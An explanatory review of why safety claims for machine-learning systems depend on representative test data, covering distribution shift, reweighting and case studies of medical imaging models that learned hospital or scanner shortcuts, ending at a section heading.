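# Representative Training and Test Data in Safety-Critical Machine Learning: Evidence from Medicine, Industrial Robots and Aviation

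## What representative data means and why a safety claim depends on it

Data are representative when each kind of example appears about as often as it does where a machine-learning system will work. Such a system learns its rule for turning inputs into answers from examples, rather than getting it from a programmer. These might be chest X-rays labelled with a diagnosis, or factory images in which someone has drawn a box around every person. Developers can seldom tell whether the finished rule is good by inspecting it, so they test it on further examples, count the mistakes, and use that count to infer how the system will behave on a ward, on a factory floor or in an aircraft. The inference is justified only for conditions like those the examples came from. Much of the case for using a safety-critical system, one whose mistakes can injure or kill, therefore depends on how closely those conditions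 match the ones it will work in.

Developers normally split their examples into training, validation and test data. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2021), a set of recommendations from engineers at the French railways and at suppliers such as Thales and Safran, describes this division. Developers use training data to set the model's parameters, the internal numbers that make up its rule. They use validation data during training to check that the model works on examples outside the training set and to choose settings such as the learning rate. They use test data once the model is finished, to measure how well it performs. In medicine, "validation" usually means testing a finished model. External validation uses data from a place that supplied none of the training data, and local validation uses data from the site that is about to use the model.

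### Conditions, and how often they occur

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written list of conditions under which a system's designers intend it to work. For a camera that stops a robot when a person comes near, the list might cover lighting levels, distances, clothing and postures. At its simplest, the list gives no frequencies, although *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) counts a careful account of how probable each input is among the requirements for defining an ODD. The deployment distribution is how often each kind of input, and each true answer, occurs where people use the system. Two warehouses can have the same ODD but different deployment distributions if staff in one pick from waist-high shelves and staff in the other spend half the day crouching.

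Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, note that real operating conditions are often broader than the ODD, and they measure representativeness only where the two overlap. This is a reasonable way to define a measurement, but tests inside the ODD do not cover the remaining conditions. Operators have to keep the system out of those conditions or detect out-of-distribution inputs as they arrive, meaning inputs unlike those engineers used to train or calibrate the model.

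A claim such as "misses fewer than 1% of people" is incomplete unless it specifies which people and where. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the deployment distribution defines the population to which such a claim applies, so the claim should name its domain from the start.

Developers rarely know this distribution. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population without knowing how that population is distributed. Taken strictly, this would rule out such a demonstration in almost every real case. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues instead estimate the distribution from limited observations and carry the uncertainty through, so that their measure of the mismatch, a statistical distance between two distributions, is an interval. Even their deliberately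 simple example, which has five factors with two values each (such as clear or adverse weather, and day or night), requires estimating the frequencies of 32 combinations. Their approach seems more useful because it treats representativeness as a matter of degree, which observers can know within limits.

### Representative, complete and balanced data

*Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, is a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for the safety of artificial intelligence in cars. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. The specification calls a dataset representative when its distribution "corresponds to the information in the environment of the phenomenon to be captured" and when it is "free of biases", as quoted by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. In other words, representativeness is the degree to which a dataset's distribution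 matches the deployment distribution.

Whether data are free of bias depends on the task and the place of use, so the clause about bias largely overlaps with the requirement that data match the deployment distribution. Cappi and colleagues show a small set of pictures in which every cat sits indoors beside a food bowl and every dog stands outdoors against a green background. The bowl is a bias if the task is to tell cats from dogs, but not if the task is to detect animals eating. A feature that predicts the answer in the dataset but has no dependable link to it elsewhere is called a shortcut, and a model can score very well by relying on one.

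A dataset is complete if every relevant condition, or combination of conditions, appears in it, however rarely. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of an incomplete dataset, one with no night-time images for a system that has to work at night. Adding a few night images isn't enough to make the data representative. If a plant runs half its shifts in the dark, a dataset with one night image in a thousand is still badly unrepresentative. Nor does representative sampling guarantee completeness. If a dangerous posture occurs in one image out of 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 images has about a 61% chance of containing no instance of it.

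Researchers use "representative" to mean either that data match the population's proportions or that they include every part of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, call the first "reflection" and the second "coverage". They reviewed 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. Sixty-six described their data in terms of coverage and only 15 as a miniature of a population. A dataset described as "representative" may therefore not have the right proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports that the European aviation regulator, EASA, separates the two ideas, treating representativeness as sampling according to the distribution prescribed for the inputs and completeness as its own requirement.

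*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out the best-developed method for building a safety case for machine learning. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers using AMLAS write down requirements for their data under four headings and then check the datasets against them.

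*Relevant* data match the intended setting. For a diagnostic model in British hospitals, each X-ray should look like those from the machine types used there, so that the model isn't developed on image artefacts from other machines. *Complete* data span the measurable dimensions of that setting. A model for patients with liver failure, for example, might need examples across a stated range of bilirubin, a blood measurement. The number of combinations grows fast. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 for a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven sorts of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. They accept that the data for most practical systems will have gaps, which developers must find and justify.

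*Balanced* data have the required spread of examples over classes or over features such as sex. As an example of imbalance, AMLAS cites a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, though doctors would use it for both sexes. *Accurate* data have correct measurements and correct labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the correct labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. Wrong labels make an error count unreliable even when the images closely match those seen in the clinic.

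In *Sufficiency of training data*, a companion guide, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson distinguish balance, which can be assessed from the dataset alone, from completeness, which requires comparing the dataset with the operating domain. Balance can conflict with representativeness. A dataset with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients is balanced by class but does not resemble the patients at a screening clinic. Conversely, the kidney data, though unbalanced by sex, would be representative in that respect for a hospital system whose patients are 94% men.

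None of the four AMLAS properties is quite the same as representativeness. Relevance applies to each example, and a set of relevant examples can still come in the wrong proportions. Balance is about proportions, but not necessarily those of the deployment. The omission showed when Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, went through AMLAS with two makers of medical AI and asked which of the four properties would cover a change in the distribution of the data. They reached no consensus. AMLAS lets developers add their own properties, and a match with the deployment distribution seems an obvious candidate.

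### Measured error and field error

Proportions matter so much because a model that has stopped learning is usually deterministic. Pai explains that such a model gives the same answer to the same input every time, so it is either always right or always wrong on any particular input. Unlike a valve, it does not wear out or break down at random, so its chance of failure depends entirely on which inputs arrive. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities of the inputs the model gets wrong.

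Write x for an input, y for its true answer, and wrong(x, y) for a quantity that is 1 when the model's answer to x differs from y and 0 when it agrees. Then

measured error ≈ Σ P_test(x, y) · wrong(x, y)

field error = Σ P_deployment(x, y) · wrong(x, y)

The sums run over all pairs of input and answer. The first line is approximate because a test set is a finite sample, and the approximation improves as the sample grows. Both lines use the same function wrong(x, y) and differ only in their weights, which more test data from the same source will not change.

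Suppose a factory's person detector has a false-negative rate (the share of people it misses) of 1% for people standing upright and 30% for people crouching. If 5% of the people in the test set are crouching, the measured rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%. If 20% of the people in the factory are crouching, the rate there is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 30% = 6.8%. The detector misses people almost three times as often in the factory as in the test, even though its rate for each posture is the same.

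Anyone who knows both mixes can repair the estimate by reweighting. Each test example gets a weight equal to its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test data:

w(x, y) = P_deployment(x, y) / P_test(x, y)

field error = Σ P_test(x, y) · w(x, y) · wrong(x, y)

Here each crouching person counts 0.20/0.05 = 4 times and each upright person 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84 times. Among 1,000 test people, the detector misses on average 9.5 upright and 15 crouching. After weighting, those become 8 and 60, which gives 68 misses in 1,000, or 6.8%. Survey statisticians routinely weight data this way. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a survey of American adults that deliberately included extra Black, Hispanic and young respondents, then weighted the answers to match the population.

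Even where reweighting works, it increases sampling error. The 30% figure for crouching people rests on only 50 examples, and quadrupling their weight magnifies any error in it. The standard error of the reweighted 6.8% is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 if 200 of the 1,000 people in the test set were crouching. Reweighting also assumes that crouching people in the test set resemble those in the factory. If the test set shows volunteers in a bright laboratory, but crouching people in the factory are half hidden behind pallets, the 30% figure is wrong for the factory and changing the weight won't correct it.

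Reweighting fails for a condition that is absent from the test data, because the weight would require dividing by zero and there are no results to multiply it by. Suppose that 2% of the people in the factory are lying on the floor, that the test set includes nobody lying down, and that the detector misses 6.8% of everyone else, the rate already found. The overall miss rate then lies between 6.7%, if the detector finds everyone on the floor, and 8.7%, if it finds none of them, and the test data cannot narrow that range.

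Safety targets are often far stricter than two percentage points. Pai describes a warning system for taxiing aircraft in which the learned component that detects No Entry signs may fail on at most 2 in 10,000 flights. If the component always failed in an untested condition present on one flight in a thousand, that condition alone would cause five times the allowed number of failures. Data therefore needs to be complete as well as representative, because reweighting can't correct for a condition that has no examples.

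### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data and the deployment distribution. An engineer's options depend on the kind of shift. The joint probability of an input x and its true answer y is P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability of the answer given the input. It also equals P(y) · P(x | y).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. The crouching workers are an example. To correct for the shift, engineers only need to know how often each kind of input occurs at the new site, which they can estimate from ordinary footage without labelling each person in it.

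In a shift of prevalence, or label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, but cases and non-cases each look the same as before. This is easy to overlook in medicine because the usual measures of a test, sensitivity and specificity, stay the same when prevalence changes. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Suppose both are 90%.

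| Per 1,000 people | Disease in 20% | Disease in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or about 16% |

A doctor who learned to trust the alarm in a specialist clinic, where one patient in five has the disease, would find that about five in six alarms were false in general screening. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, and the overall error is 100 in 1,000 in both columns. The AUC, the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), is also unchanged, because it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Reweighting recovers the right-hand column from the left using only the new prevalence, by counting each sick patient 0.1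 times and each healthy one 1.225 times. This assumes that cases are equally easy to spot in both settings, which may well be false if the clinic sees people at a later stage of illness.

The worst kind is concept shift, a change in the relation between input and answer. P(y | x) changes, so the same input requires a different answer. A hospital causes this immediately when it adopts a new definition of a disease. Hawkins and colleagues mention a less clear-cut case, models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. Their results are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with how full the unit is. If a crowded unit admits only people who look desperately ill to the bedside doctor, two patients with the same recorded measurements can have quite different chances of survival in two hospitals. Old examples still have the old answers, and footage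 or unlabelled records from the new site will not reveal the change. Detecting it requires new examples with their true answers, which is the main argument for local validation.

Real deployments tend to mix the three, and the mix changes over time. Cappi and colleagues consider the system's user more responsible than the dataset's builders for keeping the data representative. For instance, the user must make sure that the sensors in operation remain identical to those that collected the data.

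### Why training data may be skewed and test data may not

Training data, by contrast, have to produce a good model, and developers may use whatever mix of examples achieves that. Cappi and colleagues do not ask for training data to be strictly representative, but they do ask for the data to cover the operating domain as fully as possible. Situations that are difficult, critical or especially informative, such as an aircraft's take-off and landing, may need to be far more common in training than in operation. A developer whose detector misses 30% of crouching people would do well to collect many more images of them, whatever their true share in the factory.

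Skewed training data distort a model's predicted probabilities, because these reflect the prevalence in the training set. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and some finding is nine times as common among the sick. A well-fitted model will predict a 90% chance of disease for a patient with that finding. If only 2% of patients are sick where the model is used, the correct figure is about 16%, so someone has to adjust the output, or the threshold for an alarm, before the model goes into use.

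Test data have to support an estimate, so for them the proportions count. Cappi and colleagues recommend that operating conditions appear in the test set in the proportions expected in operation, and they give a formula for how much a test of a given size can show. If a model gets a share p̂ of n test examples wrong, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate p satisfies

p ≤ p̂ + √(2 p̂ ln(1/δ) / n) + 2 ln(1/δ) / n

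The person detector had a measured error rate of 2.45% on 10,000 people, which gives an upper bound of 2.9% at 95% confidence. Its error rate in the factory was 6.8%. The formula is correct, but it holds when the test examples are drawn independently from the target distribution, and these came from a different one. A larger test set from the same source would only have brought the bound closer to the error rate on that other distribution.

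In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues ask for a separate set of verification data, gathered to break the model and concentrated on hard conditions inside the operating domain. They also want this set kept from the developers, because a developer who knows which examples cause failures can produce a model that passes on those examples and still fails on others of the same kind. The error rate on such a set doesn't estimate the error rate in operation, but the set is useful for finding weaknesses. Cappi and colleagues allow hard cases as additional tests beside the representative set. A single set can serve both purposes if the testers record the condition of every example and know how common each condition is in operation. They can then include extra examples of crouching people, for instance, and weight the error rate for each condition by how often that condition occurs in operation.

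The bound's other assumption is that the samples are independent, and video data easily violate it. Ten thousand frames from one afternoon's recording of four workers contain far less information than images of ten thousand people. If neighbouring frames land in both the training and the test set, the model is tested on near-copies of its training data. Abbaspour and colleagues also count it as a violation when all the data come from the same surroundings. A random split of one hospital's records has this problem even when no patient appears in both sets. The test set then matches the training set almost perfectly, and the measured error can be a sound estimate for that hospital's scanners and patients over the months when the records were made. It doesn't show how much the error would change at the next hospital.

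## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) examined whether a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from one hospital system also works in others. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems for the study. They knew of no earlier study that had checked this for neural networks in radiology, although companies were already developing such models.

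The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120 of the images, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and a network of care providers in Indiana 3,807. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Zech and colleagues attributed this difference to the patients and the labelling. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while everyone in the Indiana data was an outpatient. The software that processed Mount Sinai's radiology reports also counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist only raised it as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the other two datasets.

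The researchers trained a convolutional neural network, a common design for recognising images, on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both. They kept each patient's images together, so that nobody appeared in both the training and the test set, and they used the Indiana images only for testing. The models had these AUCs:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
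|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer with access only to the first two hospitals would have reported an AUC of 0.931 for the joint model, which scored 0.815 in Indiana. But the 0.931 was already suspicious, because the joint model scored 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone. Within either hospital, it separated sick from healthy patients about as well as a model trained only there. Almost all of its apparent advantage came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals. To show how easy those comparisons are, Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and it had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

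### How the hospital came to predict the disease

Bayes' rule explains why pooling the two hospitals has this effect:

odds of disease, given image and hospital = odds of disease at that hospital × LR(image)

LR(image), the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common such an image is among the hospital's patients with pneumonia than among those without it. The odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658, or about 0.52, at Mount Sinai and about 0.012 at NIH, so they are about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai. Few signs in a blurry, shrunken X-ray can change the odds that much, so a network greatly reduces its training error by learning to tell the hospitals apart.

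A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which looked different at each site. But the network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or file compression might account for this.

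A random split then puts the same tokens and processing into the test set, where they appear with pneumonia as often as in the training set. The shortcut therefore works on the test images too and raises the score. In Indiana, by contrast, all the patients come from one place, so the hospital's marks can't separate sick patients from healthy ones.

The AUC of 0.931 is correct for the pooled data, but many of the pairs behind it compare a sick patient at one hospital with a healthy patient at the other, which no doctor has to do. Developers could have caught the problem by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital, since adding the same amount to every patient's score within a hospital doesn't change how those patients rank.

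Scoring a model separately on each hospital's X-rays doesn't help if the model recognises the department instead of the disease. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the inpatient X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency ones. Zech and colleagues worked out how the network told them apart only after looking through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

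To test the explanation directly, the researchers built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the division of those cases between the hospitals varied. The last column below gives the AUC of a rule that sorts patients only by hospital, calculated from the prevalences alone.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana | Sorting by hospital |
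|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

When pneumonia is equally common at the pooled hospitals, the internal and external scores are nearly the same. As the difference in prevalence grows, the internal score rises and the external score seems to fall. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps that for the balanced group (0.645 to 0.819). In the main experiment, the joint model also had the highest Indiana score of the three models. The study therefore gives strong evidence that pooling data from dissimilar hospitals makes a test misleading, but weaker evidence that it makes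 the model worse.

### COVID-19 models and the source of the picture

In 2020 many research groups built COVID-19 detectors by taking images of infected patients from one collection and images of everyone else from another, so an image's source matched its diagnosis exactly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with X-rays from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used, which ends in 2015. Any systematic difference between the journal figures and the NIH X-rays therefore perfectly predicted the diagnosis.

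The second dataset seemed much less likely to contain shortcuts, because both its positive and its negative images came from the Valencia region of Spain and one research team had published them. Models did well on unseen images from the dataset they were trained on, but those trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Models trained on the Valencia data also did badly on the first dataset. The Valencia negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, in different years, which was apparently enough for models to learn shortcuts.

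DeGrave and colleagues considered two other explanations for the gap. Two simpler models had the same gap, which suggests that the network's complexity was not the cause. The gap also persisted when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the task might have changed between datasets. Journals tend to print X-rays with visible disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have clear lungs.

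They then looked for the features behind the predictions. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a model's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left/right markers, arrows, image edges or the diaphragm. A second kind of network, trained to make negative images look positive and vice versa, altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also altered the markers and borders. The most convincing evidence comes from editing the images directly, because saliency maps can be hard to interpret. When the researchers swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. At most a handful of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners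 of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

External validation can also miss some shortcuts. In X-rays from a new hospital, a network can still detect the patient's sex and whether the beam passed from front to back or back to front. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both the training data and the new hospital's data, relying on it will raise the external score. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

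*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the limits of cleaning up the images. The researchers cropped the images to the lungs, avoided low-resolution pictures from PDF files and removed a large age difference between the groups, but their models still separated COVID-19 from other pneumonia by source. They suggest that a dedicated COVID-19 ward with its own X-ray machine might be enough to cause this.

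Another approach is to train a model to ignore a known confounder. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a model to ignore the direction of the X-ray beam and got better results at an outside hospital. The same technique can't remove the hospital's influence when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, because a model that completely ignored the source would have to ignore the diagnosis too. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise having each institution collect both positive and negative cases. This seems right, and it is easiest to do before data collection starts.

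### How common the loss is

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. The paper's own review, of six studies of CT and MRI models from 2022 to 2025, is more reassuring. The median AUC loss was about 0.03, though specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points.

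Both figures rest on very little evidence. Only four of the six studies reported AUC in both settings. Four reported specificity in both, and in two of those four it rose at the outside hospital. The 24-point fall came from one model for detecting broken necks, tested on 50 older patients with fractures and 50 without. Its specificity dropped from 94% to 70% while its sensitivity hardly changed (85% and 86%), so a hospital that audited only missed fractures would not have noticed the drop.

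Borra, Dey and colleagues (*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, 2026) cite an average AUC loss of 0.05 for prostate MRI models on scans from another manufacturer or protocol, in data from 13 European centres. Accuracy can also fall within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, 2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from the same institution, collected over overlapping periods. The AUC was 0.76 on the set that had supplied the training data and 0.67 on the other.

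Averages like these describe only the models that someone tested elsewhere and wrote up. Suleman and colleagues searched for papers mentioning external validation or multiple centres, but discarded 222 of 318 because they contained no external validation. Developers who suspect that a model will fail elsewhere have little reason to test it there, and a disappointing result may never reach a journal. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis*, a review of models for bone disease, found comparable AUCs in only eight of 58 studies.

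This selection probably makes the published losses too small. In particular cases it could make them too large, since researchers often choose an external dataset because it is available, and it may be harder than ordinary practice. Zech and colleagues point out that a model can even do better on external data, for instance if its home data have careless labels and the external data consist of clear-cut cases. It seems safe to expect some loss at a new hospital, but the reviews don't support any particular figure.

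### Adding more hospitals

A natural response is to train on data from more hospitals. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital source. For every ordered pair of collections and each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they compared a model trained on the first hospital's data with one trained on data from both, making 108 comparisons. They tested both models on patients from both hospitals, which favours the extra data because the added hospital is one of the two in the test.

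The researchers judged each model by its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy across four groups of test patients (sick and healthy at each hospital). By this measure, adding images from the second hospital made the model worse in 47 of the 108 combinations, or about 43%. When the researchers held the total number of training images fixed, the share rose to 51%.

The errors suggest that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. If one hospital has more disease, a model that guesses from the hospital will be right about that hospital's sick patients and the other's healthy ones, and wrong about everyone else. In 37 of the 47 bad combinations, adding data raised accuracy for the patients this guess would get right and lowered it for the rest. Performance also tended to drop more when the added hospital had much less of the disease than the original one. As in Zech's study, the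 hospital was easy to identify. From a central patch of only 8 by 8 pixels, a network could identify which of the four sources an image came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Compton and colleagues then balanced the data by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. Balancing improved the model in 45 of the 47 combinations where extra data had hurt, but the balanced model also outperformed the one trained on a single hospital in only 33. Balancing made the model worse in 26 of the 61 combinations where extra data had helped, probably because it discarded images.

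Worst-group accuracy is a severe test, and these models generally did poorly on it, with a median of 0.16 for pneumonia. It also depends on the probability threshold for flagging a patient as sick. Adding a hospital with little disease lowers the predicted probabilities, so fewer sick patients cross a fixed threshold, and a new threshold might recover some of the loss. The study also didn't include a third hospital, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on two hospitals does better at the next one. Zech's Indiana results suggest that it might, and Suleman and colleagues saw smaller losses in models trained at several centres, though in only a couple of studies. Adding hospitals is probably worthwhile if each has a similar share of sick patients. Otherwise, developers need to compare the model trained on more hospitals with the one trained on fewer, group by group, before assuming it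 is an improvement.

### Auditing a dataset before training

All the tests described so far need a trained model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have developed a way to look for likely shortcuts in the data before training. *Data AUDIT* (2023) introduced the method for medical images and showed, with hundreds of trained models, that it could find almost invisible artefacts. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) extended it to text and tables in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, under the name G-AUDIT.

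G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as the hospital or the patient's age, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here A is the attribute, Y is the diagnosis, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis (its entropy) and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. In the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data, knowing the hospital removes about a third of the uncertainty about pneumonia. Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. A network could predict "Mount Sinai" just from signs of pneumonia, so where the disease affects the image, the auditors train separate networks on sick and healthy patients. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high, as they would have been for the hospital in Zech's data.

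Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a public set of 25,331 skin lesion images, labelled malignant or benign. The attributes with the highest combined scores were the year of collection and the image's height and width, probably because they indicate the camera or clinic. Age had some utility but was hard to detect. Unberath, one of the researchers, gives a similar example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. If a cancer clinic's photographs often include a ruler and a general clinic's don't, a model can learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer.

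The auditors estimate how much harm a shortcut could do by adding an artificial mark to the images that is as predictive of the label as the real attribute. They train a model on these images, then test it on images where the relationship between mark and label is reversed. For the skin images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough upper limit, because the mark is perfectly visible and a real hospital is unlikely to reverse the pattern completely.

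An audit still needs someone who knows the medicine, because the scores can't distinguish a shortcut from a real symptom, which is also predictive and easy to detect. Low scores don't show that the data are representative, either. Skin colour had a utility of zero in these images, but they may still include too few patients with dark skin. The method also covers only recorded attributes. If Mount Sinai's files had not named the department or the machine, an audit could not have found the reversed images.

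Recording the make of the machine may not be enough. Yesil (2026), in *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy*, describes a study in *Scientific Reports* of photoacoustic imaging, which combines light and ultrasound to show blood vessels. Using images from four devices in two studies of artery disease, networks identified the individual device with 100% accuracy, even among devices of the same model. When device and diagnosis were correlated, the networks used the device to predict the disease. With only four devices, the study can't show how common such identifiable differences are in other kinds of imaging. But recording each machine's serial number takes almost no effort, and an auditor needs it to check whether a model is relying on the individual device.

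## Eye and breast screening when the imaging equipment changes

Hospitals buy scanners from several manufacturers, replace them every few years and update their software in between. A different scanner or software version can alter an image even when nothing about the patient has changed. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, measured how much this affects a system that reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light. The AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London designed the system to classify newly referred patients as urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

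The system chose the wrong group for 55 of 997 patients (5.5%) on scans from Topcon machines, the type that had supplied its training data. The two best of eight human experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% of patients when they saw only the same scans. On scans from another manufacturer's machine, the Heidelberg Spectralis, the system's error rate was 46.6%. It fell to 3.4% after the researchers retrained part of the system with 152 additional scans from that machine. They also did a smaller test on a third machine, the Zeiss Cirrus.

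| Scanner | Test scans | Errors before retraining | New scans for retraining | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon | 997 | 5.5% | none | – |
| Heidelberg Spectralis | 116 | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Zeiss Cirrus | 61 | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

The samples for the second and third machines are small. Four errors among 116 patients are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 9%, so the repaired system may be slightly better or slightly worse on the Spectralis than on the Topcon. But the fall from 54 errors to four on the same patients is too large to be due to chance.

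### Why the repair needed so few scans

The system consists of two neural networks. The first turns the scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes, such as a retinal layer, a kind of diseased tissue or an image artefact. The second receives only this map and recommends a referral. A new scanner changes how fluid under the retina looks in the scan, but not what the fluid means for the patient, so only the first network needs retraining.

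The two networks also need different labels. For the first, someone outlines the tissues by hand on about three of a scan's 128 slices, which takes skill but no knowledge of what later happened to the patient. The second needs the correct referral for each patient, which depends on a diagnosis doctors may confirm only later. De Fauw and colleagues had 14,884 scans with referral decisions from the Topcon machines. They retrained the system for the Spectralis without referral decisions for any scans from that machine, but they needed 116 patients with confirmed outcomes to test whether the retraining had worked.

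On scans from the original Topcon machines, the two-stage design had no advantage in error rate. When the researchers trained a single network to go straight from scan to referral, its error rate on those scans was also 5.5%. *iERM*, a later study of grading epiretinal membrane, a layer of scar tissue on the retina, did compare the designs on data from elsewhere. Its two-stage system was better than a conventional network on two external datasets as well as on the developers' own.

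The design helps only if the map contains everything the second network needs. De Fauw and colleagues note that one label per point may not provide enough information for other diagnoses. Retraining the first network also would not help a hospital with different rules about which patients are urgent, because the second network would still apply the rules it was trained on, even when the maps were correct.

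Disagreement between copies of a network can reveal that a new scanner is causing problems. The system contained five separately trained copies of its first network, and on Spectralis scans they produced strongly different maps of the same eye. After retraining, they agreed about most structures. This check is useful because it requires no diagnosis, though copies trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

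### Photographs too poor to grade

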